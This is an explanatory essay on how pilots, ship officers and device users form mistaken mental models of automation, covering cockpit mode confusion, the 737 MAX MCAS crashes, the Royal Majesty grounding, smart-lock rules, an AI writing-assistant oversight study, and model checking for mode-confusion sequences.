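One of these tasks was to describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, pushes them towards takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then, the autothrottle will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. As at Nagoya, the pilot's command conflicts with a stored one. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it specifically, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Sarter and Woods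 call this *inert knowledge*, which a person can state when asked but doesn't think of when it is needed. Of the four pilots who gave the right answer at once, one believed that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

The pilots also had trouble leaving the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. A controller might order such a change to avoid a collision, which would leave no time for trial and error.

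Later in the approach, the researchers made the glide path signal fail. The only sign on the main display was that some indications disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking directly at that display. Researchers have since studied this problem with eye-tracking.

The results suggest that pilots learn from experience how to handle what comes up often. After entering a new target, a pilot has to press a button to engage the mode that will use it. Five of the six trainees forgot to do this at least once, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. All 14 experienced pilots could program a temporary descent from cruising height to avoid traffic, but five of the six trainees could not. The two groups differed substantially on only three of the test tasks, which did not include the aborted takeoff.

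Sarter and Woods found more gaps in pilots' understanding, especially among experienced pilots, than they would have expected from earlier surveys in which pilots rated their own understanding. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots who are unaware of a gap will not ask about it in training or report it in a survey about what they find confusing.

The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers who flew one type of aircraft. The aborted-takeoff result also relies on what pilots said they would do. In a real aircraft, a pilot might feel the levers moving forward and hold them back, as two participants said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would be ready to do this.

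### Do more hours help?

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a much larger group to test whether experience improves understanding. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which a properly working flight system had done something unexpected, and asked them for as many explanations as they could think of. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. Every pilot received the scenario about a turn after takeoff, and each of the other scenarios went to half the pilots.

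| What the aircraft did | Main reason | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam it was meant to join | It approached too sharply to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing when the pilot set a new, lower altitude | It was already capturing the previous altitude and ignored new inputs | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff when the pilot commanded a turn | It does not turn until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
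| Kept its heading when the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Missed height limits on a correctly programmed descent | It could not meet them from its position, height and speed | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those are the numbers of pilots in two of the groups, not percentages.

In the second and third events, the pilot's valid command conflicted with a built-in rule, and the system followed the rule without notifying the pilot. In most aircraft, the pilot can neither see nor change the height at which turns become possible after takeoff. Only about half the pilots could explain what had happened, even though they were reading about it at leisure and already knew something odd had occurred.

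Mauro and colleagues explain the ranking by how far each event departs from flying by hand. A pilot flying by hand who approaches a radio beam too fast and too sharply will also overshoot it, so the first event is easy to understand. Manual flying has no equivalent of altitude capture. To understand the last two events, pilots also need to know how the computer stores a route and makes calculations they cannot see.

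A pilot's rank, flight hours, years of flying and source of automation training did not predict how well the pilot did, even though the captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. Pilots with more experience of automation did slightly worse, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Pilots' performance was related to how they viewed the automation in general. A statistical model with six predictors accounted for about 29% of the variation in the number of good explanations. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. On the hardest scenario, the missed height limits, pilots who considered the system more complex also did better. A pilot can hold both views, because a system can have many rules and still follow them reliably.

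It seems at least as likely that understanding the system leads pilots to see it as predictable as the reverse. Persuading pilots that the system is predictable therefore might not help them understand it. The questionnaire also tested how well pilots could explain events, not how well they could fly, and some of the events could not have happened on the aircraft a given pilot flew.

Mauro and colleagues criticise training that makes automation seem simple by teaching only fixed procedures, because it leaves pilots unable to explain events the procedures don't cover. They want pilots to learn more than procedures, though much less than an engineer would need to know: for each mode, what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it will do when it reaches or misses them.

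### How a good model stops working

A user's model of a system can be correct at first and fail later through disuse. Sarter and Woods found that pilots stayed proficient in only some of the modes they had learned, so their knowledge of the others could fade without affecting their daily work.

A user can also remember how a system works but lose track of the current situation, as Degani did when he forgot that his cruise control was on. Mauro writes in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that to keep track, pilots have to know where to find current information, look at it, interpret it correctly and connect it with what they are trying to do.

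The system may also change. Sarter and Woods noted that flight software changes over an aircraft's life and that differences between versions caused problems for crews. A user who learned the old version well may be more confident in a wrong prediction than a beginner would be.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case because its pilots had no way to form an accurate model. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled with its nose high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left any description of MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the training for pilots moving from older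 737s did not cover it.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing information as a contributing factor.

Experience with earlier 737s could mislead a pilot about MCAS. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS to keep trimming while the pilot pulled, because it was meant for that situation. The manuals gave pilots no reason to revise a belief that had held for thousands of flight hours.

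Boeing argued that crews did not need to know about MCAS because a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, which every 737 pilot had learned to stop with two cut-out switches. There is some support for this. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds after he had finished. The crew that crashed also had to deal with several other warnings from the same faulty sensor. They would have had to recognise a runaway stabiliser that did not behave like a typical one, without knowing that MCAS existed.

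Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash, but knowing about the function did not guarantee that pilots could recover from a failure. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 met a similar failure and did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. All 157 people aboard died.

### Is a surprise somebody's failure?

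Nobody can reasonably blame the Lion Air pilots for not knowing about a function that their manuals left out. Blame is less clear in most surprises, because information about the automation's behaviour was usually somewhere in the cockpit or the manual, but the pilot did not have it in mind at the time.

In their field survey, De Boer and Dekker compared two explanations of automation surprise. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute it to complacency. People who have seen automation work well come to trust it too much and stop checking it, so their attention falls short of some ideal standard. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field see surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complex situation. People interpret events through their current understanding and revise that understanding when something doesn't fit. On this view, the knowledge needed to fly the aircraft is spread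 across the crew, the displays and the automation, so a surprise reveals poor coordination among them, not just one person's lapse.

De Boer and Dekker used answers from the survey of 200 Dutch pilots, 180 of whom described a recent automation surprise. They drew three contrasting predictions from the two explanations.

| Question | If complacency is the cause | If surprise is part of sensemaking | What pilots reported |
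|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event reduce trust in the automation? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a large reduction |
| Who discovered the problem? | Often an alert or a colleague | Often the pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the system | 63% included a system malfunction among the causes |

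De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favoured sensemaking. The result on trust is the most informative. If pilots had been overestimating the automation's reliability, many should have trusted it less after it behaved unexpectedly, but most said their trust had not fallen. However, the pilots were rating their own trust afterwards, and those who are surprised several times a year may have adjusted their trust long before the latest surprise.

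The result on discovery is weaker because of how the survey worked. It asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so a pilot who stopped monitoring and never discovered the problem would have nothing to report. Pilots may also remember the problems they found themselves better than those somebody else pointed out, a possibility De Boer and Dekker acknowledge.

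The result on causes depends on how De Boer and Dekker interpreted what the pilots called "system malfunction". They counted it as a lack of understanding because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That must be right for some of the events, but probably not all. In the reports that Trippe and Mauro reviewed, about a quarter of the surprises with an identifiable trigger apparently came from the automation or other equipment.

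The percentages for the other causes also need careful reading. Pilots could name several causes, so the 180 events produced 315 answers. Pilots cited too much trust 38 times and poor situational awareness 25 times, which the paper reports as 12% and 8% of the answers. As shares of the events, the basis the paper uses for the 63%, they are 21% and 14%. The figure for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems was 19%. If that is also a share of events, pilots cited too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

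The survey is therefore good evidence that one surprise usually does not destroy a pilot's trust. It cannot establish how many surprises resulted from inattention, because nobody recorded what the displays showed, where the pilots were looking or what they knew beforehand. Both explanations may also apply to the same event. A pilot may stop checking a display because it has rarely shown anything useful, so the display helps to cause the lapse in attention.

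One pilot's answer fits neither account well. The aircraft had turned back towards an earlier point on its route after the crew programmed a new approach. The pilot knew exactly why it happened and was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

### Locked or unlocked?

People at home get no recurrent training and often haven't read a manual. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how internet-connected devices affect relationships, found that unclear documentation leads users to form contradictory mental models of what their devices do. Two residents may confidently disagree about how the heating works.

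Yarosh and Zave (2017), in *Locked or Not*, described situations in which the features of a smart door lock conflict and asked people to predict whether the door would be locked. For example, one feature may be set to lock the door for security while another is set to unlock it for convenience, so the lock needs rules to decide between them. Software engineers call this a *feature interaction*.

Suppose one feature locks the door at ten every night and another unlocks it when a resident's phone comes near. The resident takes out the rubbish at five past ten and comes back in. If the latest command takes priority, the door unlocks and stays unlocked until ten the next night. The rule takes one line of code, but the resident has to remember the order of two events and realise that the lock will not repeat the earlier command.

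Yarosh writes that what is clear and predictable to a computer may not be so to a person. In her summary of the study, people assumed that an automated lock would err towards keeping the door locked, even where leaving it unlocked would be more convenient and more like an ordinary lock. This mistake is reassuring, so it can go unnoticed. Someone who wrongly thinks the door is locked may go to bed without checking it, whereas the opposite mistake becomes obvious when they try the handle.

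People thus expect a device to resolve conflicting instructions in a particular way before they have learned anything about it. They probably base this expectation on the device's purpose, which for a lock is keeping people out. A designer could reduce surprises without explaining anything by adopting the rule people already expect. That will not work where people's expectations differ or where the expected rule is a bad one. For example, a lock that always favours security might shut a child out of the house.

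### When a better model does not help

A recent experiment with an AI writing assistant gives a reason for caution about simply explaining systems better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little prior knowledge of such tools to write a job application letter in up to 20 minutes, using an assistant that suggested how to continue the text. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produced the suggestions and how the text on the page affected them. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate grammar or spelling mistake.

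The people who saw the longer video did better on questions about the assistant's inner workings. Rismani and colleagues had expected them to supervise it better too, but they did not. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates. The better-informed group had more errors per word in their letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to their letters' length. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly between the groups.

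Overtrust is one possible explanation, since people who feel they understand a tool may check its output less. The better-informed group found the assistant somewhat easier to use, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But almost everyone noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and nobody in the interviews described leaving a known mistake uncorrected.

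The result needs replication. The analysis of accepted faulty suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot study with eight people found the opposite: 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no effect of native language on the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but 48 people are too few to rule one out.

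The longer video's content also matters. It explained how the assistant generated and filtered suggestions, but this did not help anyone tell which suggestions were faulty. Hearing about the filtering might even have given the impression that the system had checked them. Pilots who learn that an autothrottle pushes the levers forward below 64 knots can use that fact directly in an aborted takeoff, but knowing roughly how a language model works does not tell a writer whether the sentence on the screen contains a mistake.

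Researchers also disagree about how to measure a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, drawings, prediction tests and comprehension scales, which rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Mauro's pilots gave explanations, Yarosh and Zave's participants made predictions, and the letter writers answered a quiz and then used the tool. A person might do well on one test and badly on another, so the results do not give a single measure of how well people understand automation.

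Sanchez and colleagues expect the problem to become harder with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf across files and applications and may adapt as they are used. They give the example of a programmer who believes a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If the agent can read them, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. This can happen without anything looking wrong on the screen, so using the agent for longer would not correct the belief.

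## Do people notice a change that is only displayed?

The programmer whose coding agent reads ignored files sees no sign of it on the screen. But when an airliner's autopilot changes mode, a label in front of each pilot changes too. If displaying a change were enough to make people notice it, mode confusion would be rare in airliners.

### The flight mode annunciator

The label is part of the *flight mode annunciator*, a strip along the top of the primary flight display, where each pilot also reads speed, height and the aircraft's angle to the horizon. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) describes the strip's text as codes of two to four letters. Separate parts of the strip cover engine thrust, direction and vertical path. For example, "LNAV" means the autopilot is following the stored route, and "V/S" means it is holding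 a chosen rate of climb or descent. The strip also lists *armed* modes, which take over only when a condition is met, such as reaching a radio beam.

Designers had good reasons to rely on this strip. It shows the system's actual mode, whereas a button or dial may show only what a pilot asked for. It is always visible, next to instruments that pilots check constantly. Modes change many times in an ordinary flight, mostly as the crew expects, and a sound for every change could soon become a nuisance. Manufacturers have called the annunciator the only trustworthy source of information about modes, according to research that Albano and colleagues cite.

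Older cockpits made a sound when the mode changed, though the flight manuals never mentioned it. In a letter published in AeroSafety World's *Talking senses about cockpit alerts* (2009), a pilot recalled that mechanical annunciators used small flags, which clicked as they flipped and caught the pilot's attention. The click disappeared when screens replaced the flags, so mode changes that had been announced, in the terms used for the thermostat, were now only displayed.

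Some of these changes settle a conflict. For example, an airliner descending along a computed path at a planned speed may be unable to keep to both if it meets a tailwind that the computer had not allowed for. According to Albano and colleagues, the automation first gives priority to the path, letting the aircraft exceed the planned speed by a limited amount (15 knots in some cases) and drift up to 150 feet above the path. If that is not enough, it stops following the path and controls the speed instead. The strip then changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD" (VNAV stands for vertical navigation). These letters show the crew which target now has priority, but not why it changed or how far the aircraft will end up from its path.

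### Where pilots look

Albano and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Randall Mumaw and others in which crews usually spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the annunciator. Whether pilots look soon after a change matters more than their total viewing time, since they can read a short code in a moment.

In a 2006 study, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews. The crews monitored the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the annunciator. They paid very little attention to it when they were not expecting a mode change, which is when an indirect mode transition would surprise them.

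Pilots may miss a displayed mode change without being negligent. Albano and colleagues summarise an explanation by Polson and Javaux: when a pilot engages a mode, other indications change too, the throttles may move, and the aircraft begins to manoeuvre. Experienced pilots learn these patterns and use them to confirm that the mode has engaged. This works well for a change the pilot has just commanded, but badly if the aircraft's behaviour stays the same at first. An aircraft cruising level in the wrong mode, for example, may fly exactly as it would in the right one.

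Making the strip more conspicuous has not solved the problem. Boeing displays put a temporary green box around a new mode, yet crews still missed 30–40% of mode changes in Boeing research that Rosenkrans described in *Autoflight Audit* (2008).

A second pilot helps less when both pilots tend to miss the same changes. A crew in which each pilot missed 35% of changes would miss about 12% if the pilots' misses were independent, but 35% if they always missed the same changes. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found that the two pilots' attention tended to shift together. When flying pilots looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, monitoring pilots did the same instead of compensating.

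Some airlines ask pilots to read mode changes aloud, but a pilot can announce a change only after seeing it on the display. An advisory committee told the FAA (2016) that research on the method had produced mixed results. Airlines reported that calling out every change added to crews' workload, and that pilots missed call-outs when they were busy. Crews also saw little use in announcing changes that were normal and expected.

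An incident report in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK* describes how both pilots of an ERJ-145 regional jet confirmed a new altitude of 3,000 feet and started to descend. They then missed a change in the vertical mode, and the delay before they discovered it may have let the aircraft stray far from its intended path. Confirming the altitude could not have revealed the later mode change.

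### The descent that did not start

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested whether looking at the annunciator is enough. They recorded what 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked at and did during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, and also tested their knowledge of the modes. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and height much more than the automation's settings. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed automatically.

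The researchers also planted false mode labels and unsuitable settings. Mumaw and Billman describe one of these tests in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. The aircraft was cruising in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the current altitude. Boeing's automation normally enters this mode when the altitude a pilot has set by hand conflicts with the programmed vertical profile. The aircraft had to be in VNAV PTH to begin its programmed descent, but it would fly level in either mode until the point where the descent should have started.

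Four of the 20 pilots made sure that the aircraft was in VNAV PTH in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing. If the four who corrected the mode had also looked at the label, fewer than a third of the 13 pilots who looked at it acted. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why it had.

With only 20 participants, the share of similar pilots who would correct the mode could plausibly be between about 6% and 44%. Even at 44%, most would fly past the descent point. The test covered one unusual setting on one type of aircraft, so it cannot give a general rate for missed mode changes.

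Pilots can fail in three different ways between the appearance of a label and the right response.

| Failure | What happens | Pilots in the VNAV ALT test |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The pilot's eyes never reach the label | Apparently seven |
| Looking without seeing | The pilot's eyes rest on the label, but it does not register | Some of the nine who looked and did nothing |
| Seeing without grasping the consequence | The pilot reads "VNAV ALT" but does not realise that the aircraft will stay level | The rest of those nine |

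Automation gives people reasons not to look. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews an experiment in which people without pilot training had to detect failures in an automated monitoring system while doing two other tasks by hand. When they did the monitoring themselves, they detected over 70% of failures. When automation did it and they had to check the automation, they detected far fewer. Detection did not drop when checking was their only task, which suggests that they put their attention where they thought it was needed. In another experiment in the review, the rarer a signal was, the less likely people were to detect it.

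People can also look straight at something and miss it. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which viewers followed part of the action in a video while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. Almost half the viewers failed to notice such unexpected events. A pilot who expects to read VNAV PTH may likewise miss the last three letters. The pilot may also be thinking about something else. In a simulator study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, which Gouraud and colleagues discuss, pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more of the work and they had no part in it.

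Even a pilot who reads the label correctly has to know what it implies. Mumaw and Billman give the example of the autothrottle mode HOLD. In this mode the autothrottle does not manage the speed at all, though a pilot might take the word to mean that it is holding the speed.

An eye tracker can detect a failure to look, but it can't show whether someone who looked failed to see the label or failed to understand it. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. For example, a researcher can briefly hide a display and ask what it showed, or ask separately how a mode behaves. The distinction matters to designers because a chime, or a signal the pilot can feel or catch in peripheral vision, might help a pilot who isn't looking at the strip but wouldn't teach a pilot what VNAV ALT does.

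### How common is the confusion, and does the aircraft matter?

The early studies of glass cockpits involved aircraft built on similar principles, so the problem might have been limited to those aircraft. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. Its thrust levers also stay still when the automation changes engine power, which removes one of the cues that Polson and Javaux described. Sarter and Woods collected A320 pilots' accounts of automation surprises and of how they monitored the automation, and later ran a simulator study.

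Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, so the change in design philosophy had not eliminated the problem. The aircraft's greater independence also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted. Determining whether the problem had become less common would require comparable tests on different types of aircraft.

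Albano and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how often pilots notice mode confusion. In June 2021, 145 pilots answered a questionnaire distributed through a Brazilian crew association and message groups. They reported an average of 2.01 episodes in their last year of flying (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.41). News coverage has credited a survey with the same main figures to Joris Field, who helped develop the sensemaking account of surprise.

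| Episodes in the last year | Pilots |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| 1–3 | 75 |
| 4–6 | 17 |
| 6–10 | 3 |
| 10–15 | 1 |
| More than 20 | 1 |

The average is approximate because pilots chose from ranges. The published figure matches the result of using the midpoint of each range and counting "more than 20" as 20. Using this method, the two pilots with the most episodes account for about 11% of the total, and excluding them lowers the average to 1.8. One of them had also said that they experienced mode confusion "rarely". The participants were volunteers, and 81% flew the Boeing 737, so the survey does not represent airline pilots in general.

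The Airbus pilots reported an average of 1.2 episodes a year, compared with 2.04 for the Boeing pilots. There were only a dozen or so Airbus pilots and the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that the Airbus design is better. Albano and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

The modes most often involved were VNAV SPD, VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT. These are the modes in the tailwind example and the simulator test, where the automation has to choose between targets or between a programmed plan and a pilot's setting. A pilot who sees one of them appear has to work out which target the system has dropped.

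Most episodes did little harm. In 81 of the 145 answers about consequences, respondents said the flight was unaffected. Similarly, de Boer and Hurts found in their Dutch survey that fewer than 10% of the automation surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Their yearly average was higher, but their survey also covered surprises other than mode confusion, so the two averages do not conflict.

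Pilots discovered the confusion themselves in 113 cases, a colleague pointed it out in 24, and an alert revealed it in two. As in the Dutch survey, pilots could report only the confusion they eventually noticed, so the true rate must be higher. For the same reason, it is unclear whether pilots with more flying hours reported fewer episodes because they get confused less often or because they notice less of their confusion.

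Alerts had revealed few of these cases, but when Albano and colleagues asked pilots for the best remedy, only 14% chose better cockpit alerts, while 35% chose monitoring the annunciator and calling out changes. Pilots may be right that more alerts would bring new problems, but eye tracking has shown that pilots don't monitor the annunciator reliably.

### One second of chirps on the Royal Majesty

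The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty missed a weak signal for more than a day before the ship ran aground in 1995. It had left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a stored track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current.

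About 52 minutes after departure, the connection to the receiver's antenna separated, according to a letter from the NTSB (1997). The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to *dead reckoning*, which means estimating a position from the last known one, using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind or current. This case involved no conflicting instructions, and falling back on a cruder method was reasonable as long as the crew knew about it.

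The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then continuously displayed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The whole display was 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The receiver also had a switch that could activate an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The receiver did mark the data it sent to other equipment as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for this, so it kept steering by those positions. A loud alarm on the bridge for position errors did not help either. The NTSB (1995) explained in an earlier letter that the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Because the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions drifted away from the ship's true position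 together.

For more than 30 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. The officers plotted its position hourly from GPS data, so they had many chances to see the codes. They all testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" during their watches before the grounding, though they had seen both codes at other times and understood them. If their testimony is accurate, they missed the codes rather than misunderstood them, either because they never looked at that part of the display or because they looked at the coordinates without seeing the letters beside them.

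A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and could have exposed the error, but most of the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer said that he compared the two systems' positions at 5 and 6 p.m. on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the error, which had been growing for more than a day, and with the Loran-C reading after the grounding, which gave the ship's true position.

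Meanwhile, a much more prominent display, a map on the radar screen, wrongly showed the ship close to its intended track. This reassured the officers, and they interpreted other evidence to fit. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the captain that he had detected the buoy on radar.

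After dark, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to the second officer, who took no action. Radio towers on Nantucket carry flashing red lights that are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

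The ship ran aground at about 10:25 p.m., roughly 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

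One grounding is not enough to show how often crews miss such signals. This crew had not stopped checking altogether, since the captain repeatedly asked about buoys, but each check either used the GPS position or depended on an officer who believed it. A persistent external alarm would have had a good chance of alerting the officers to the problem, because they knew what "DR" meant. It would have helped the 747 pilots less, because they looked at "VNAV ALT" and did not understand it.

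## Can designers find silent mode changes before a system is used?

A persistent alarm would probably have helped the Royal Majesty's officers, but a designer has to know which mode changes need one. Accidents and simulator studies reveal some of these changes, usually after the system has been built. Since the 1990s researchers have also used computers to look for them. They write down what a machine does and what its user believes it does, then search for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions no longer match.

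### Two machines, one set of inputs

The method describes both the system and the user's mental model as *state machines*. A state machine lists the possible states and, for each one, the state that follows each possible input. Degani's cruise control has at least three states: off, holding a stored speed, and overridden by the accelerator. A driver who believes pressing the accelerator switches the cruise control off has a model with only the first two. Suppose both machines receive the same inputs: store 40 mph, press the accelerator, and release it. The car ends up holding 40 mph, while the driver's model ends up at "off".

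A user could press the controls in endlessly many orders, but a small machine can reach only a few states. A *model checker* is a program that starts from the initial state, tries every possible input, records any new states and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated condition, it prints the sequence of inputs that led there. To find mode confusion, designers set the condition that the user's model and the machine agree about something important, such as whether the aircraft will stop climbing.

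The usual alternative to model checking is to have test pilots fly a prototype. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, accepts that a test pilot's expectations are closer to those of airline pilots than anything written into a program. But test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He argues that in hardware and protocol design, searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. He recommends using model checking in addition to trials with people.

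### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. It is one of five cases reported by Everett Palmer of NASA in which crews strayed from their altitude. An air traffic controller had cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed a function called altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute.

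At 4,000 feet the captain pressed a button that switched the autopilot to climbing at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched itself to a capture mode, because the aircraft was close enough to its target altitude to start levelling off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

The autopilot followed the latest command, so it left the capture mode and climbed at the new rate. But it had disarmed altitude capture when it entered the capture mode, so nothing would stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its target. The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

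The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed. To the captain, the two instructions were compatible, since the aircraft could climb faster and still stop at 5,000 feet. They conflicted in the autopilot because, close to the target, only the capture mode enforced the altitude limit, and any new climb command replaced that mode.

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) represents the pilot's model and the autopilot as two small state machines. The table below gives the next state after each of three events. It leaves out the buttons for arming the capture and holding the altitude.

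| Current state | Pilot changes climb rate or speed | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's model: no limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Pilot's model: limit set | Limit set | Limit set | Holding altitude |
| Autopilot: not armed | Not armed | Not armed | Not armed |
| Autopilot: armed | Armed | Capturing | Holding altitude |
| Autopilot: capturing | **Not armed** | Capturing | Holding altitude |

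The pilot's model has no capturing state. This omission is harmless by itself, because a useful mental model leaves out details and the aircraft will stop at its target whether the autopilot is armed or capturing. The model and the autopilot agree as long as the autopilot is in one of those two states whenever the pilot believes a limit is set. The cell in bold breaks this condition. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target, and the pilot then changes the climb rate. The autopilot now has no limit, although the pilot's model still has one. Murφ, the model checker Rushby used, found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

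The cockpit displayed the change, but too late for the captain to read it before acting. The part of the flight mode annunciator that lists armed modes went from "ALT" to blank only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. After that, the crew could have caught the problem only by noticing the missing word during the remaining climb of about 900 feet, which takes about 14 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute.

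In a slower climb, the problem can go unnoticed for much longer. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann quote a pilot whose altitude capture had disarmed while the aircraft was climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed. When a controller asked for their altitude, they were at 28,500 feet, and the pilot immediately started down to 24,000. If the aircraft should have levelled off at 24,000 feet, then at that rate it had been above its limit for about 15 minutes.

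### Repairs that create new surprises

Before Rushby's analysis, Leveson and Palmer (1997) examined the same autopilot by hand in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. Nancy Leveson's group kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, including indirect mode transitions. The list led them to the automatic switch to the capture mode. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its target altitude, so that a pilot could change the climb rate at any point without losing the altitude limit.

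Rushby applied this repair to his own model and ran the search again. The repair removed the original surprise but produced another, and his repair for that one produced a third.

| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that causes a disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, near the target, change the climb rate | The pilot expects a limit, but there is none |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft holds its altitude | Arm the capture, press altitude hold | The autopilot disarms the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
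| Altitude hold suspends the capture without disarming it | Arm the capture, near the target, press the arming button again | The pilot thinks the limit is off, but the aircraft still levels off |
| Autopilot ignores the arming button while capturing | None found | The search covers all seven states |

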